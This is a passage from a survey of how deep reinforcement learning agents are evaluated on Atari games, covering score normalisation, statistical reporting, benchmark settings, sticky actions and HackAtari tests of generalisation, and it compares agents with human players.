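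Wayfarer trains a network to describe each screen with a few numbers that change as slowly as possible during play. Panama Joe's position within a room changes constantly, but he rarely moves from one region of the pyramid to another, so the slowest numbers tend to track his moves between regions. For each of five such numbers, Wayfarer learns one option that raises the number and one that lowers it. These ten options often lead towards places that random moves would seldom reach.

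Some slow changes have nothing to do with the agent. In Freeway, an early version of the slowest-changing number tracked the two slowest cars, which the chicken cannot influence. Lintunen and Machado therefore also trained the network to identify each of the agent's actions from the screens before and after it. The number then tracked the chicken's height on the screen.

A second network learns how to carry out the options, and a third chooses whichever of the ten options and 18 ordinary actions should earn the most points. An option has a one-in-five chance of ending at each step, so it lasts five steps on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent mostly chose options soon after it found a new room and went back to single actions as the room became familiar. It also used options it had learned in the first room to climb ropes and avoid skulls in rooms it had never seen.

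Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games that the Agent57 team had picked as especially difficult. Wayfarer used the same settings for every game, with sticky actions, five runs and 200 million frames. They compared it with Rainbow and with DreamerV3, which practises in a learned model of the game. The scores are averages, and the last column gives Wayfarer's human-normalised score.

| Game | Human | Rainbow | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Wayfarer, human-normalised |
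|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 0 | 1,619 | 136% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 116% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 114% |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 101% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 40 | 1,829 | 4,187 | 88% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 160 | 26,287 | 34,418 | 49% |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 16,930 | 35,640 | 5,077 | 28% |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,055 | 5,829 | 1,935 | 6% |
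| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −3.1 | 3% |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,961 | −29,709 | −99% |

Wayfarer's median score over the ten games was 69% of the human reference, and its mean was 54%. These are the best results on this set for an agent that learns from one copy of the game at a time. Wayfarer roughly matched DreamerV3, which plays several copies at once. Rainbow's published scores came from easier tests without sticky actions, so the test settings probably don't explain Wayfarer's lead over Rainbow. Much of that lead came from the options. In shorter runs of 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median was 2.5 times as high with options as without them.

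On Montezuma's Revenge alone, Wayfarer is no better than the older methods. Ali Taïga and colleagues' Rainbow agents, using pseudo-counts or RND, averaged about 5,000 points after the same number of frames and with sticky actions. But their bonuses were tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, and they scored much less than Wayfarer on Private Eye. One of Wayfarer's options in Private Eye learned to travel through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes, collecting a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach.

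Pitfall! remains unsolved for agents of this kind. A fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had options that crossed a deadly pool, jumped over holes and travelled underground, but it never averaged a positive score. Skiing is difficult because the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. Wayfarer did worse there than random play, which scores about −17,100. In Beam Rider, a shooting game with frequent rewards, it scored less than a third as much as Rainbow. Lintunen and Machado suggest giving the agent a longer memory than its stack of recent frames, keeping it able to learn late in training, and letting it plan with its discovered options.

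## Re-analyses of how scores were measured and compared

Most comparisons between Atari agents use one number, such as a median human-normalised score. Five games from the 2013 ALE paper show how much the calculation affects that number. BASS, one of the paper's learning agents, represented the screen as a coarse grid of colours and pairs of colours. Bellemare and colleagues reported its scores next to those of random play and of a person who had never played an Atari game. The last column applies the human-normalised formula for illustration only, as the 2013 paper did not rescale its scores by the human player's.

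| Game | BASS | Random play | Beginner | BASS, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 860 | 288 | 620 | 172% |
| Seaquest | 665 | 108 | 156 | 1,160% |
| Boxing | 16 | −1 | −2 | −1,700% |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 712 | 6,087 | 107% |
| Zaxxon | 2,069 | 0 | 820 | 252% |

BASS beat the beginner in all five games. Its median normalised score is 172%, but its mean is about −2%, slightly worse than random play.

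The negative mean comes from Boxing, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The beginner lost by two points on average and random play lost by one. The formula divides by the difference between these scores, −1, so better agents get lower normalised scores. Another agent in the same paper, which read the console's memory instead of the screen, won by 44 points and would get −4,500%.

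In Seaquest the beginner beat random play by only 48 points, so BASS's 557-point lead over random play counts as nearly twelve times human ability. Asterix has a milder version of the same problem, since random play earns almost half of the beginner's score. Random play earns nothing in Zaxxon, so the normalised score is simply BASS's score divided by the beginner's. H.E.R.O. is the only one of the five games where the beginner played far better than chance and the agent had a demanding standard to meet.

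If the beginner had tied at Boxing instead of losing by two points, BASS would have scored +1,700% on that game. Its mean over the five games would have risen from −2% to 678%, and its median from 172% to 252%.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Bellemare and colleagues had already seen a single game distort the mean in their own results. They rescaled scores against a set of trivial players, the best of which earned 2 points in Zaxxon. One learning method, LSH, earned 3,365 points there, or about 1,700 times the trivial players' range. That game alone made LSH look far better than every other method by the mean.

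The median avoids this but ignores most of the results. With 57 games, it is the 29th-highest score, so an agent could drop to zero on the 28 games below it without changing the median. Fan (2021) adds in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that researchers can raise the median by adjusting their settings for the few games near the middle.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean. For ten runs on each of 26 games, this means sorting the 260 scores, dropping the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and averaging the remaining 130. In the BASS example, dropping Boxing and Seaquest leaves an average of 177%. With so few games, however, a bad reference score can still distort the interquartile mean, which would be 528% if the beginner had drawn at Boxing.

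The interquartile mean can also miss progress on the hardest ALE games. If an agent made its first progress on Pitfall! or Montezuma's Revenge, those games might still be in its lowest quarter of scores, which the mean excludes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed reporting other measures beside it, including the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 100%, with no credit for exceeding 100%. When they applied several measures to well-known agents, the ranking changed with the measure. Newer agents typically scored higher on average, but some seemed to have become worse on the games where they were below human level.

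### Which human?

The human reference score for Seaquest has varied widely. The 2013 beginner scored 156, Naddaf had scored 1,286, and the first DQN paper used 28,010. If random play (108 points) counts as 0% and the human score as 100%, BASS's 665 points come to 1,160%, 47% or 2%, respectively.

The games tester from DeepMind's 2015 paper then became the standard human baseline. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the human world record, which they found for 58 of 61 games on Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video-game records. On the usual scale, where the tester is 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%. Measured against the records, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2% and beat the record on only two games, although their median of 223% on the usual scale had looked superhuman.

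World records are an extreme standard, however. A record is the best single game by the best of many players, sometimes after several hours of play, while an agent's score is an average over many games. An agent at 4% of the record could still be better than nearly everyone who owned the console. The comparison does refute the claim that passing the tester's score makes an agent superhuman, and it shows far more room for improvement than the usual scale does.

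Fan completed the list of records for all 57 standard games. Measured against these records, Agent57, the first agent to pass the tester on every game, has a mean score of 126%. A few enormous scores can lift this mean too, so it doesn't show that Agent57 beat most of the records. Fan also objected to the measure behind Agent57's reputation, which caps each game at 100% so that only games below human level matter. Agent57 leads on the capped score, but MuZero beats it on both the ordinary mean and the ordinary median. Fan also had an interest in the new measure, which ranked Fan's own agent, GDI-H³, first.

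### Lives, frames and time limits

By 2017 hundreds of papers had used the ALE, and Machado and colleagues found that these papers tested agents under many incompatible rules. Rerunning another group's agent took a lot of computation, so researchers usually copied its published scores into their own tables, even when those scores came from tests with different rules.

The amount of training varied between papers. In the 2013 paper, each agent trained for 5,000 games. Good players survive longer in many Atari games, so an agent that learned quickly also got more practice than one that learned slowly. DQN's rule of counting frames is fairer, but papers did not always say whether they counted skipped frames. Training for "50 million" could mean 50 million frames or 50 million decisions, which is 200 million frames at four frames per decision.

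Papers also differed in which score they reported. DeepMind tested DQN regularly during training and reported the best version, which hides instability. In Centipede, for example, an agent that used the older Sarsa(λ) algorithm with hand-designed features reached a high score early and then lost most of it. Machado and colleagues recommended reporting the average score over the last 100 training games before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so that an agent has to keep what it has learned.

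They then ran DQN and the Sarsa(λ) agent on 60 games under these rules, and each beat the other on the same number of games. DQN seemed to gain little from its later training, since its scores were significantly better at 200 million frames than at 100 million on only 18 of the 60 games. With only five runs per game, they may have missed some real improvements. Still, the Sarsa(λ) agent had matched DQN, the field's best-known agent, without a neural network. However, people who had studied Atari screens designed its features, which appeared only after DQN.

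Toromanoff and colleagues measured how much the rules affect a single algorithm's score. They retrained Rainbow with Machado and colleagues' settings: sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions, and no signal when the agent loses a life. Its median score fell from 4.20% of the world record to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules, though some of it may come from a different implementation. They could do only one run per game on the full set, but when they ran 14 games five times each, the median varied by only about 0.2 points.

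They also found that Machado and colleagues had left open the time limit on each game. Many papers stopped a game after 30 minutes and others after five. In Atlantis and Enduro a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to how long it is allowed to play. The table compares Rainbow's results with world records under three time limits.

| Limit on each game | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
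|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Once several agents can survive until the time limit, small differences in their scores are weak evidence of which is better. The limit also caused mistakes. The original PPO paper reported 2,311,815 points on Atlantis, which Toromanoff and colleagues considered impossible in 30 minutes. The C51 paper made a similar error and later corrected it.

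Removing the limit exposed faults in the software. In Battle Zone the emulator could get stuck, after which even 20 hours of random actions would not score a point or end the game. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore stopped a game only after five minutes without reward. In Asterix the score counter resets to zero at one million, and the ALE reports this as a loss of a million points. An agent that reaches 1,050,000 points is recorded as having 50,000, so a weaker agent can appear to beat it.

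These problems persisted into the 2020s. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) trained DQN on five games, changing one setting at a time and running each version five times. DQN's scores depended heavily on how many frames each action was repeated for and how many past frames the network saw. They also depended heavily on whether it could use all 18 joystick actions or only the useful ones (eight in Phoenix), and on whether losing a life ended a training episode.

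Many researchers use their software library's defaults for these settings. Castro compared the defaults of popular libraries. Gymnasium and Dopamine continue the episode after a lost life, while Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL treat it as the end of the episode. These two libraries also press the fire button at the start of games that require it. If a researcher compares DQN from Dopamine with PPO from CleanRL and keeps the defaults, the two agents will have trained on slightly different tasks.

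### An opponent with the wrong settings

One agent may have had more tuning than another even when both follow the same rules, as happened in the first results on Atari 100k. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced the benchmark and reported that SimPLe, which trains inside a learned model of the game, was much more sample-efficient than Rainbow.

The SimPLe team had made some effort to be fair, trying 12 combinations of settings for Rainbow and training five agents with each. But they did this only on Pong, and for up to a million steps, ten times the length of the test. The chosen settings therefore suited long training. Rainbow played 20,000 steps before it began to learn, a fifth of the steps allowed on Atari 100k, and then updated its network only once every four steps.

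van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had a theoretical reason to doubt the result. A replay memory can do much of what a learned model does. It lets an agent improve its estimates by further computation without any new play, and everything in it really happened. If a program uses a learned model only to invent the next step from situations it has already seen, the best it can hope for is to reproduce what the memory would have supplied.

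"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" (2019) changed Rainbow in three ways. The modified agent began learning after 1,600 steps, updated its network after every step, and built its targets from 20 future rewards instead of three. It matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps, and its median was about 25% higher than SimPLe's after 100,000. It did better on 17 of the 26 games and used 3.2 million replayed samples, while SimPLe used 15.2 million samples generated by its learned model.

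Two of the three researchers had helped to create Rainbow, so they knew it well and had an interest in its reputation. But *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with another retuned Rainbow. It found no clear winner between the two methods, although SimPLe took more than three weeks to train and Rainbow less than a day. These results show that most of SimPLe's apparent advantage came from the settings used for Rainbow in the original comparison. They are only weak evidence against learned models in general, since later agents that used them did much better on Atari 100k.

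### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same program can end with quite different scores, because the network starts from random weights and the agent explores partly at random. In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues averaged 30 runs per game. Deep networks require too much computation for that many runs. Even five runs on 50 or more games take over 1,000 days of processor time. Machado and colleagues report that the original DQN results came from a single run per game, and Agarwal and colleagues report that the Rainbow paper also used one. By 2021 most papers used three to ten runs.

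To find out what so few runs can establish, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games. They then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs, treating each sample as a separate paper's results, and recalculated the median each time. The medians varied so much that a paper could easily have ranked the algorithms differently by luck. For example, van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow may well be better than the 2020 version, although its published scores were lower.

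They also tested how large an improvement a researcher could detect by comparing one algorithm, SPR, with a hypothetical version whose scores were higher by a fixed percentage. Using medians, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean required far fewer. Small samples also bias the median. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over a competing method, DrQ.

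They suggest that researchers who can't do 100 runs report a range. A program draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates the average score for this set, then repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages form the range, called a confidence interval. This works fairly well with ten runs per game, but with only three the interval is too narrow.

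CURL, a popular method, owed its position partly to a different scoring rule. Its reported scores were the maximum over several evaluations instead of performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored the 2019 Rainbow in the same way, it did far better than CURL's published results, although CURL had previously appeared to be the better method.

The same doubts apply to the standard 200-million-frame test. "Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" claimed a better median for its agent, Munchausen-IQN, than for a version of Rainbow, but the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. C51's interval also overlaps with DQN's when DQN uses Adam, a newer optimiser for adjusting a network's weights. Overlap doesn't prove that two methods are equal, and Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference itself. But a better optimiser might have produced some of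 the gains that researchers credited to predicting a distribution of returns.

This does not cast doubt on the largest gains of the decade. Rainbow's median score was about 227% and MuZero's was 2,041%. Luck cannot plausibly explain a gap that large, although MuZero also used far more computation. The evidence is much weaker for the many papers that claimed to beat the previous best by 10% or 20%.

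### What five games can predict

Aitchison and colleagues estimated that a single run of Rainbow on all 57 games would cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and a single run of Agent57 about $110,000. Many researchers therefore tested on a few games they picked themselves. Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games that would predict the median score on all 57.

Since the published scores they had collected differ by factors of hundreds, they first took logarithms, and then fitted a weighted sum:

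$$\log_{10}(1+\text{median}) \approx \sum_i c_i \log_{10}(1+z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is an algorithm's human-normalised percentage score on game *i*, with negative scores set to zero, and $c_i$ is the weight for that game. They tried every eligible set of five games and kept the set that best predicted the results of algorithms left out of the fitting.

The winning set, Atari-5, consists of Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Its predictions are typically within about 10% of the true median. For MuZero, for instance, it gives 2,091%, and the true median is 2,041%. Name This Game alone has an error of about 27%, which is lower than the 39% for the seven games that the first DQN paper used and researchers followed for years.

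Such accurate prediction is possible because scores on many of the games rise and fall together. The most closely related pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, both maze games with nearly the same rules. The five games account for 71.5% of the variation in scores across the whole set. The median over 57 games therefore contains much less independent evidence than a median over 57 unrelated games would. The main exceptions are the hard exploration games, which Atari-5 predicts badly. Algorithms that do well on Alien or Ms. Pac-Man also tend to do worse on Skiing.

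The correlations come from algorithms built by 2022 and might not hold for a new kind of agent. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on Go-Explore, which they had left out and which played under a much longer time limit. Atari-5 overestimated its median by only 12%. For four algorithms compared in a later paper, the average error was 19%, and the predictions reversed the order of two whose true medians were 109% and 129%. Five games are therefore enough to separate Rainbow from MuZero, but not to rank algorithms with similar scores.

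Sets of games chosen with less care can give quite different results. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of games, with five runs each, and reported the interquartile mean with confidence intervals. The ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another, even though Rainbow's median score on the full suite was nearly three times DQN's. Good statistics cannot correct for this, because the intervals measure random variation between training runs, not the effect of the choice of games. Castro advises relying less on averages and asking which games a method helps on, and why.

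*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested procedures for ranking agents from limited data, using the 57-game results in the Agent57 paper. Two simple procedures that had performed best on artificial data performed worst on the Atari scores. The paper presents this as a warning about combining scores across tasks.

### How held-out games disappeared

The ALE's designers wanted researchers to run a finished method on the held-out games only once, if possible. DeepMind followed most of this procedure for DQN, but its headline results on all 49 games included the five it had tuned on.

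Researchers then became less strict about keeping the games they tuned on separate from the games they tested on, as Machado and colleagues had already noticed by 2017. Even Toromanoff and colleagues, who wrote their paper to improve standards, tried four values of one setting on five games and then included those games in their main results, though not in their 14-game test of reliability. By 2025, Castro described separate tuning games as less common and said researchers presented results on a single set.

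The habit of comparing medians probably discouraged researchers from setting games aside. A researcher who set aside five games would have a median over 52, which was not directly comparable with Rainbow's median over 57. Doing so was even harder on a benchmark of only 26 games. Nobody could enforce a rule about setting games aside, since every game was freely available.

Tuning on the test games inflates scores even when nobody intends it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, each with a true median of 100%, and luck moves each measured result by about 10 percentage points. The best of the 20 results will be around 119% on average. Publishing that figure would overstate the setting's performance by 19 points, purely because the researcher picked the best result. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this error.

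Rerunning a method with new seeds doesn't correct for settings that suit only the games they were tuned on. A large step size or a strong exploration bonus may work well on the 57 games and badly on others. The results then support only the claim that the method can play these games after somebody has adjusted it to them, whereas the ALE was designed to test whether a method will learn an unfamiliar game without further help. DISCO and the exploration bonuses tuned on Montezuma's Revenge had both done worse on other games.

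Even researchers who hold out games for testing can't fully separate tuning from evaluation. A new agent usually inherits its network, four-frame input and clipped rewards from DQN or Rainbow, and the field kept those designs because they scored well on the full suite. Anyone who tunes on five games and tests on the other 52 is therefore using a method that those 52 games helped to select. After a decade of this, a clean test requires games that nobody has used.

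### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Statistical reporting has improved in some papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals, and explains that a few unusually successful runs can make an ordinary mean overstate how well an agent typically plays. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) also reports both statistics for 52 Atari games, but its score for each game summarises the best quarter of the settings tried. That score is useful to someone who can run a similar search, but it is a weaker guide to how a method would do with the first settings a user picked.

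Researchers have also used Aitchison and colleagues' short test, Atari-5. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its agents on the five games with five runs each. It also used one of them, Name This Game, to compare two ways of updating the target network, although Aitchison and colleagues had set aside other games for such decisions, including Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yar's Revenge. Using a test game mattered little in this case, because the two versions performed almost equally well.

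Many papers on Atari 100k use the same settings for every game, which rules out tuning game by game. But settings taken from an earlier agent used on the same 26 games are not independent of the test. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), for example, took nearly all of its settings from an earlier agent, Simulus, and added two of its own.

Small numbers of runs remain common. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) averages its Atari learning curves over three runs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) trained one agent per condition on each of the 26 games and tested it on 20 episodes. The spread it reports shows how much one trained agent's score varies between episodes, not how much scores would vary if the agent were retrained. The paper does warn that the published scores it quotes may come from different test procedures, a caveat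 that earlier papers often omitted.

Tests of language models on Atari games have revived old disagreements about evaluation rules. *Play to Generalize* (2025) follows an earlier language-model test in repeating each action for eight frames to save computation. Its model therefore makes half as many decisions per second as a standard Atari agent, so their scores are not directly comparable.

*AtariBench* stops every game after 30 seconds. When it instead let games run until the player had lost all its lives, scores varied much more between runs, and a short instruction to stay alive could change how a model played and its score. The fixed limit gives every model the same amount of time but tests only the opening of each game, so an agent playing Seaquest, for example, may never need to come up for air.

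## Experiments that alter the games

Two Breakout agents can have the same score for different reasons. One may have learned to follow the ball, while the other repeats a series of button presses that worked before. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something in the game and check whether each agent still scores as well.

### Memorised button presses

The Atari 2600 had no built-in source of random numbers, and the original ALE added none. Almost every game therefore began in the same state, and the same button presses always had the same result, so a sequence that earned 1,000 points once would earn 1,000 points every time.

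Machado and colleagues tested how far an agent could get by relying only on the games' determinism, using an algorithm they called the Brute. It stores everything it has played as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions with the screens and rewards that followed. Because the game never varies, trying an action once at a given point shows exactly what it does there. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the highest-scoring route, then replays that route with an occasional random action. If the random action leads to more points, the new route replaces the old one.

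The Brute uses stored screens only as labels for points in the tree. It treats two screens that differ by one pixel as entirely unrelated, so it cannot learn anything general about sharks or cars.

The table compares the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ) using hand-designed features, after 50 million frames of training. The first score in each pair comes from the original, deterministic game, and the second comes from a version with some randomness.

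| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

When the games repeated exactly, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. In an earlier test under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

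### Sticky actions

The randomness in the second scores comes from sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues added to the ALE. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the chance of a delay of at least *k* frames is 0.25ᵏ, and the average delay is a third of a frame. Agents normally hold each action for four frames, so the emulator skips a new action entirely only once in 256 times.

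This small disturbance is enough to ruin a memorised list of actions. The chance that 20 changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 1 in 300. Once one is late, the game is probably in a state that the Brute has never recorded. The Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, the usual reference score for random play. DQN and Sarsa(λ) got worse in only three of 60 games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

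DQN can therefore learn to play without exact repetition. The experiment doesn't rule out that earlier agents used repetition, because its agents were trained as well as tested with sticky actions. A 2015 experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone suggests that the training conditions matter. Networks trained without randomness did much worse when a little was added, while networks trained with randomness scored lower in the exact game but were more robust under other conditions.

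Other ways of adding randomness have drawbacks. DeepMind's random idle moves at the start of each test have no effect in Freeway, and methods like the Brute still do well because everything after the start repeats exactly. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one wrong hop can send the player off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing the joystick before landing and will probably be safe. OpenAI's Gym made each action last a random number of frames, but every action still took effect immediately, which gave the agent perfect reactions.

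Sticky actions disturb only the timing of an agent's actions. The maze, the colours and the opponent's behaviour stay the same, so an agent can perform well with sticky actions and still have learned a policy that works in only one version of the game.

### The console's own game modes

Many Atari cartridges contain several versions of a game, which players selected with console switches. Machado and colleagues made these versions available to agents. The ALE then had 48 games with more than one version, and 414 combinations of mode and difficulty across those games. The original programmers designed these versions, so the versions are as independent of AI researchers as the games themselves.

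Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames. They then had it play 100 episodes of an altered version without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on the altered version for the same number of frames. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Altered version | Trained on the default | Trained on the altered version |
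|---|---|---|
| Freeway, with buses and faster, heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, same traffic, with collisions sending the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, with vehicles that change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| H.E.R.O., starting at level 10 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout, with hidden bricks | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, with moving shields | 259 | 754 |
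| Space Invaders, with moving shields and a wider ship | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, with hidden aliens | 179 | 518 |

The last column matters because many of these versions are harder than the default. On the second Freeway version, even agents trained on it scored nothing, so the default agent's failure there is not evidence about transfer. On the other eight, agents trained on the altered version did better than the default agent, usually by a wide margin. Going up and avoiding the cars is a simple rule that would work in every version of Freeway. Farebrother and colleagues concluded that DQN had not learned this rule and had become too specialised to the traffic it trained on.

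They also tried two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, which researchers had seldom used in deep reinforcement learning: penalising large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Agents that started from a network trained this way needed considerably less play to learn the new version. So a network can contain a lot of reusable knowledge even when its policy fails on a new version.

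### Rewriting the console's memory

The built-in modes often change several things at once, and researchers can't choose which. They also can't easily edit the games, because the source code is not public. But the ALE gives access to the console's 128 bytes of memory, where a running game stores the positions and colours of its objects.

A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt worked out what many of these bytes mean. Its OCAtari software reads them and gives the agent a list of objects and their properties along with the picture. The group's later *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the bytes while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black.

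Some changes take more investigation. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, bytes 21 and 50. Changing byte 50 does nothing because the game overwrites it a moment later, but changing byte 21 moves the paddle. HackAtari grew from 50 variations on 16 games to over 224 on more than 33 games in a year.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The computer opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent can return the ball by watching the opponent.

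Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered that agents were doing this. They had built agents that base their decisions on named properties of objects and relations between them, so that a person can read the reasons for a move. The usual way of inspecting a neural network, which highlights the parts of the image that affect its decision, had not exposed the problem. In Pong it highlighted the ball and both paddles, as an observer would hope, but it doesn't show how the network uses each part.

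HackAtari tests the shortcut with a "lazy enemy" that stands still after hitting the ball until the agent hits it back. This should not make the game harder, since the ball is still visible and the opponent is, if anything, handicapped. A PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong beat the normal opponent by an average of 16.0 points in a game to 21, but lost to the lazy one by 12.6. When Delfosse and colleagues trained a new PPO agent against the lazy opponent, it won by 18.1, which shows that the algorithm and network could learn to return the ball in this version of the game.

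The drop alone doesn't prove that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. An opponent standing still in odd places produces screens that were absent from the network's training, and the agent might play badly on any unfamiliar screen. Hiding the opponent also made agents miss the ball, but a screen without an opponent is just as unfamiliar. The evidence from the readable agents is more direct. Whatever the cause, an agent that wins nearly every point against one opponent can lose to a weaker one.

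### People and agents on simplified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used HackAtari mostly to make games easier, because an agent's failure on a harder version might only reflect the added difficulty. It also compared agents with people. The study recruited participants online and analysed the results of 128, each assigned to one of 15 games. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The agents had trained for 200 million frames, only on the original games.

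The table gives typical scores before and after the change in ten of the games, for people, DQN and DeepMind's IMPALA agent.

| Game and change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
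| Pong, lazy enemy | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, bat and ball coloured red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

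The study measured each player's change relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

*M* and *M′* are the player's scores before and after the change, and *R* and *R′* are the scores of random play. In Freeway, people improved by 99%, while DQN lost its entire advantage over random play. People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA held up best of the agents that learn from the screen image, but it still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

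The recoloured games are the clearest evidence against the agents. Turning the player's boxer red in Boxing doesn't change the rules, the rewards or the best moves, yet all six image-based agents went from winning comfortably to losing narrowly. PPO agents did much better when they received masks marking the objects' positions instead of the ordinary picture. One scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the change, and won by 12 against the lazy Pong opponent. Object information helped less when the gameplay changed. Agents using decision trees over object properties had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, but they also failed on several games.

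The choice of variations makes the gap between agents and people look larger than it is. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do well. Agents coped with some of the variations left out of the human comparison. DQN's score in Breakout rose from 123 to 144 when all the bricks were red, and IMPALA's score in Star Gunner rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when flying enemies stood still.

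People always played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' networks were frozen. People also had more room to improve, because they were much worse than the agents at most of the original games. In the altered Asterix, people's scores rose fifteenfold, but random play also scored about nine times as much, so most of the gain probably came from more generous scoring.

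Results for people also depend on who takes part. In the smaller 2024 HackAtari study, with as few as three players per game, the average score in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 4,592 to 6,149 after a similar maze change. The average fell in the larger study, whose researchers suggest that players may have been tired or may have learned a safe route that the new maze blocked.

### Were the agents meant to generalise?

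The usual reply to these tests is that the agents never trained on the altered games. In ordinary Pong, an agent can score equally well by watching the opponent's paddle or the ball, so one that watches the paddle has solved the problem it was set. People bring years of experience with balls, roads and other games, and a person who had seen only one version of Pong might do no better when it changed.

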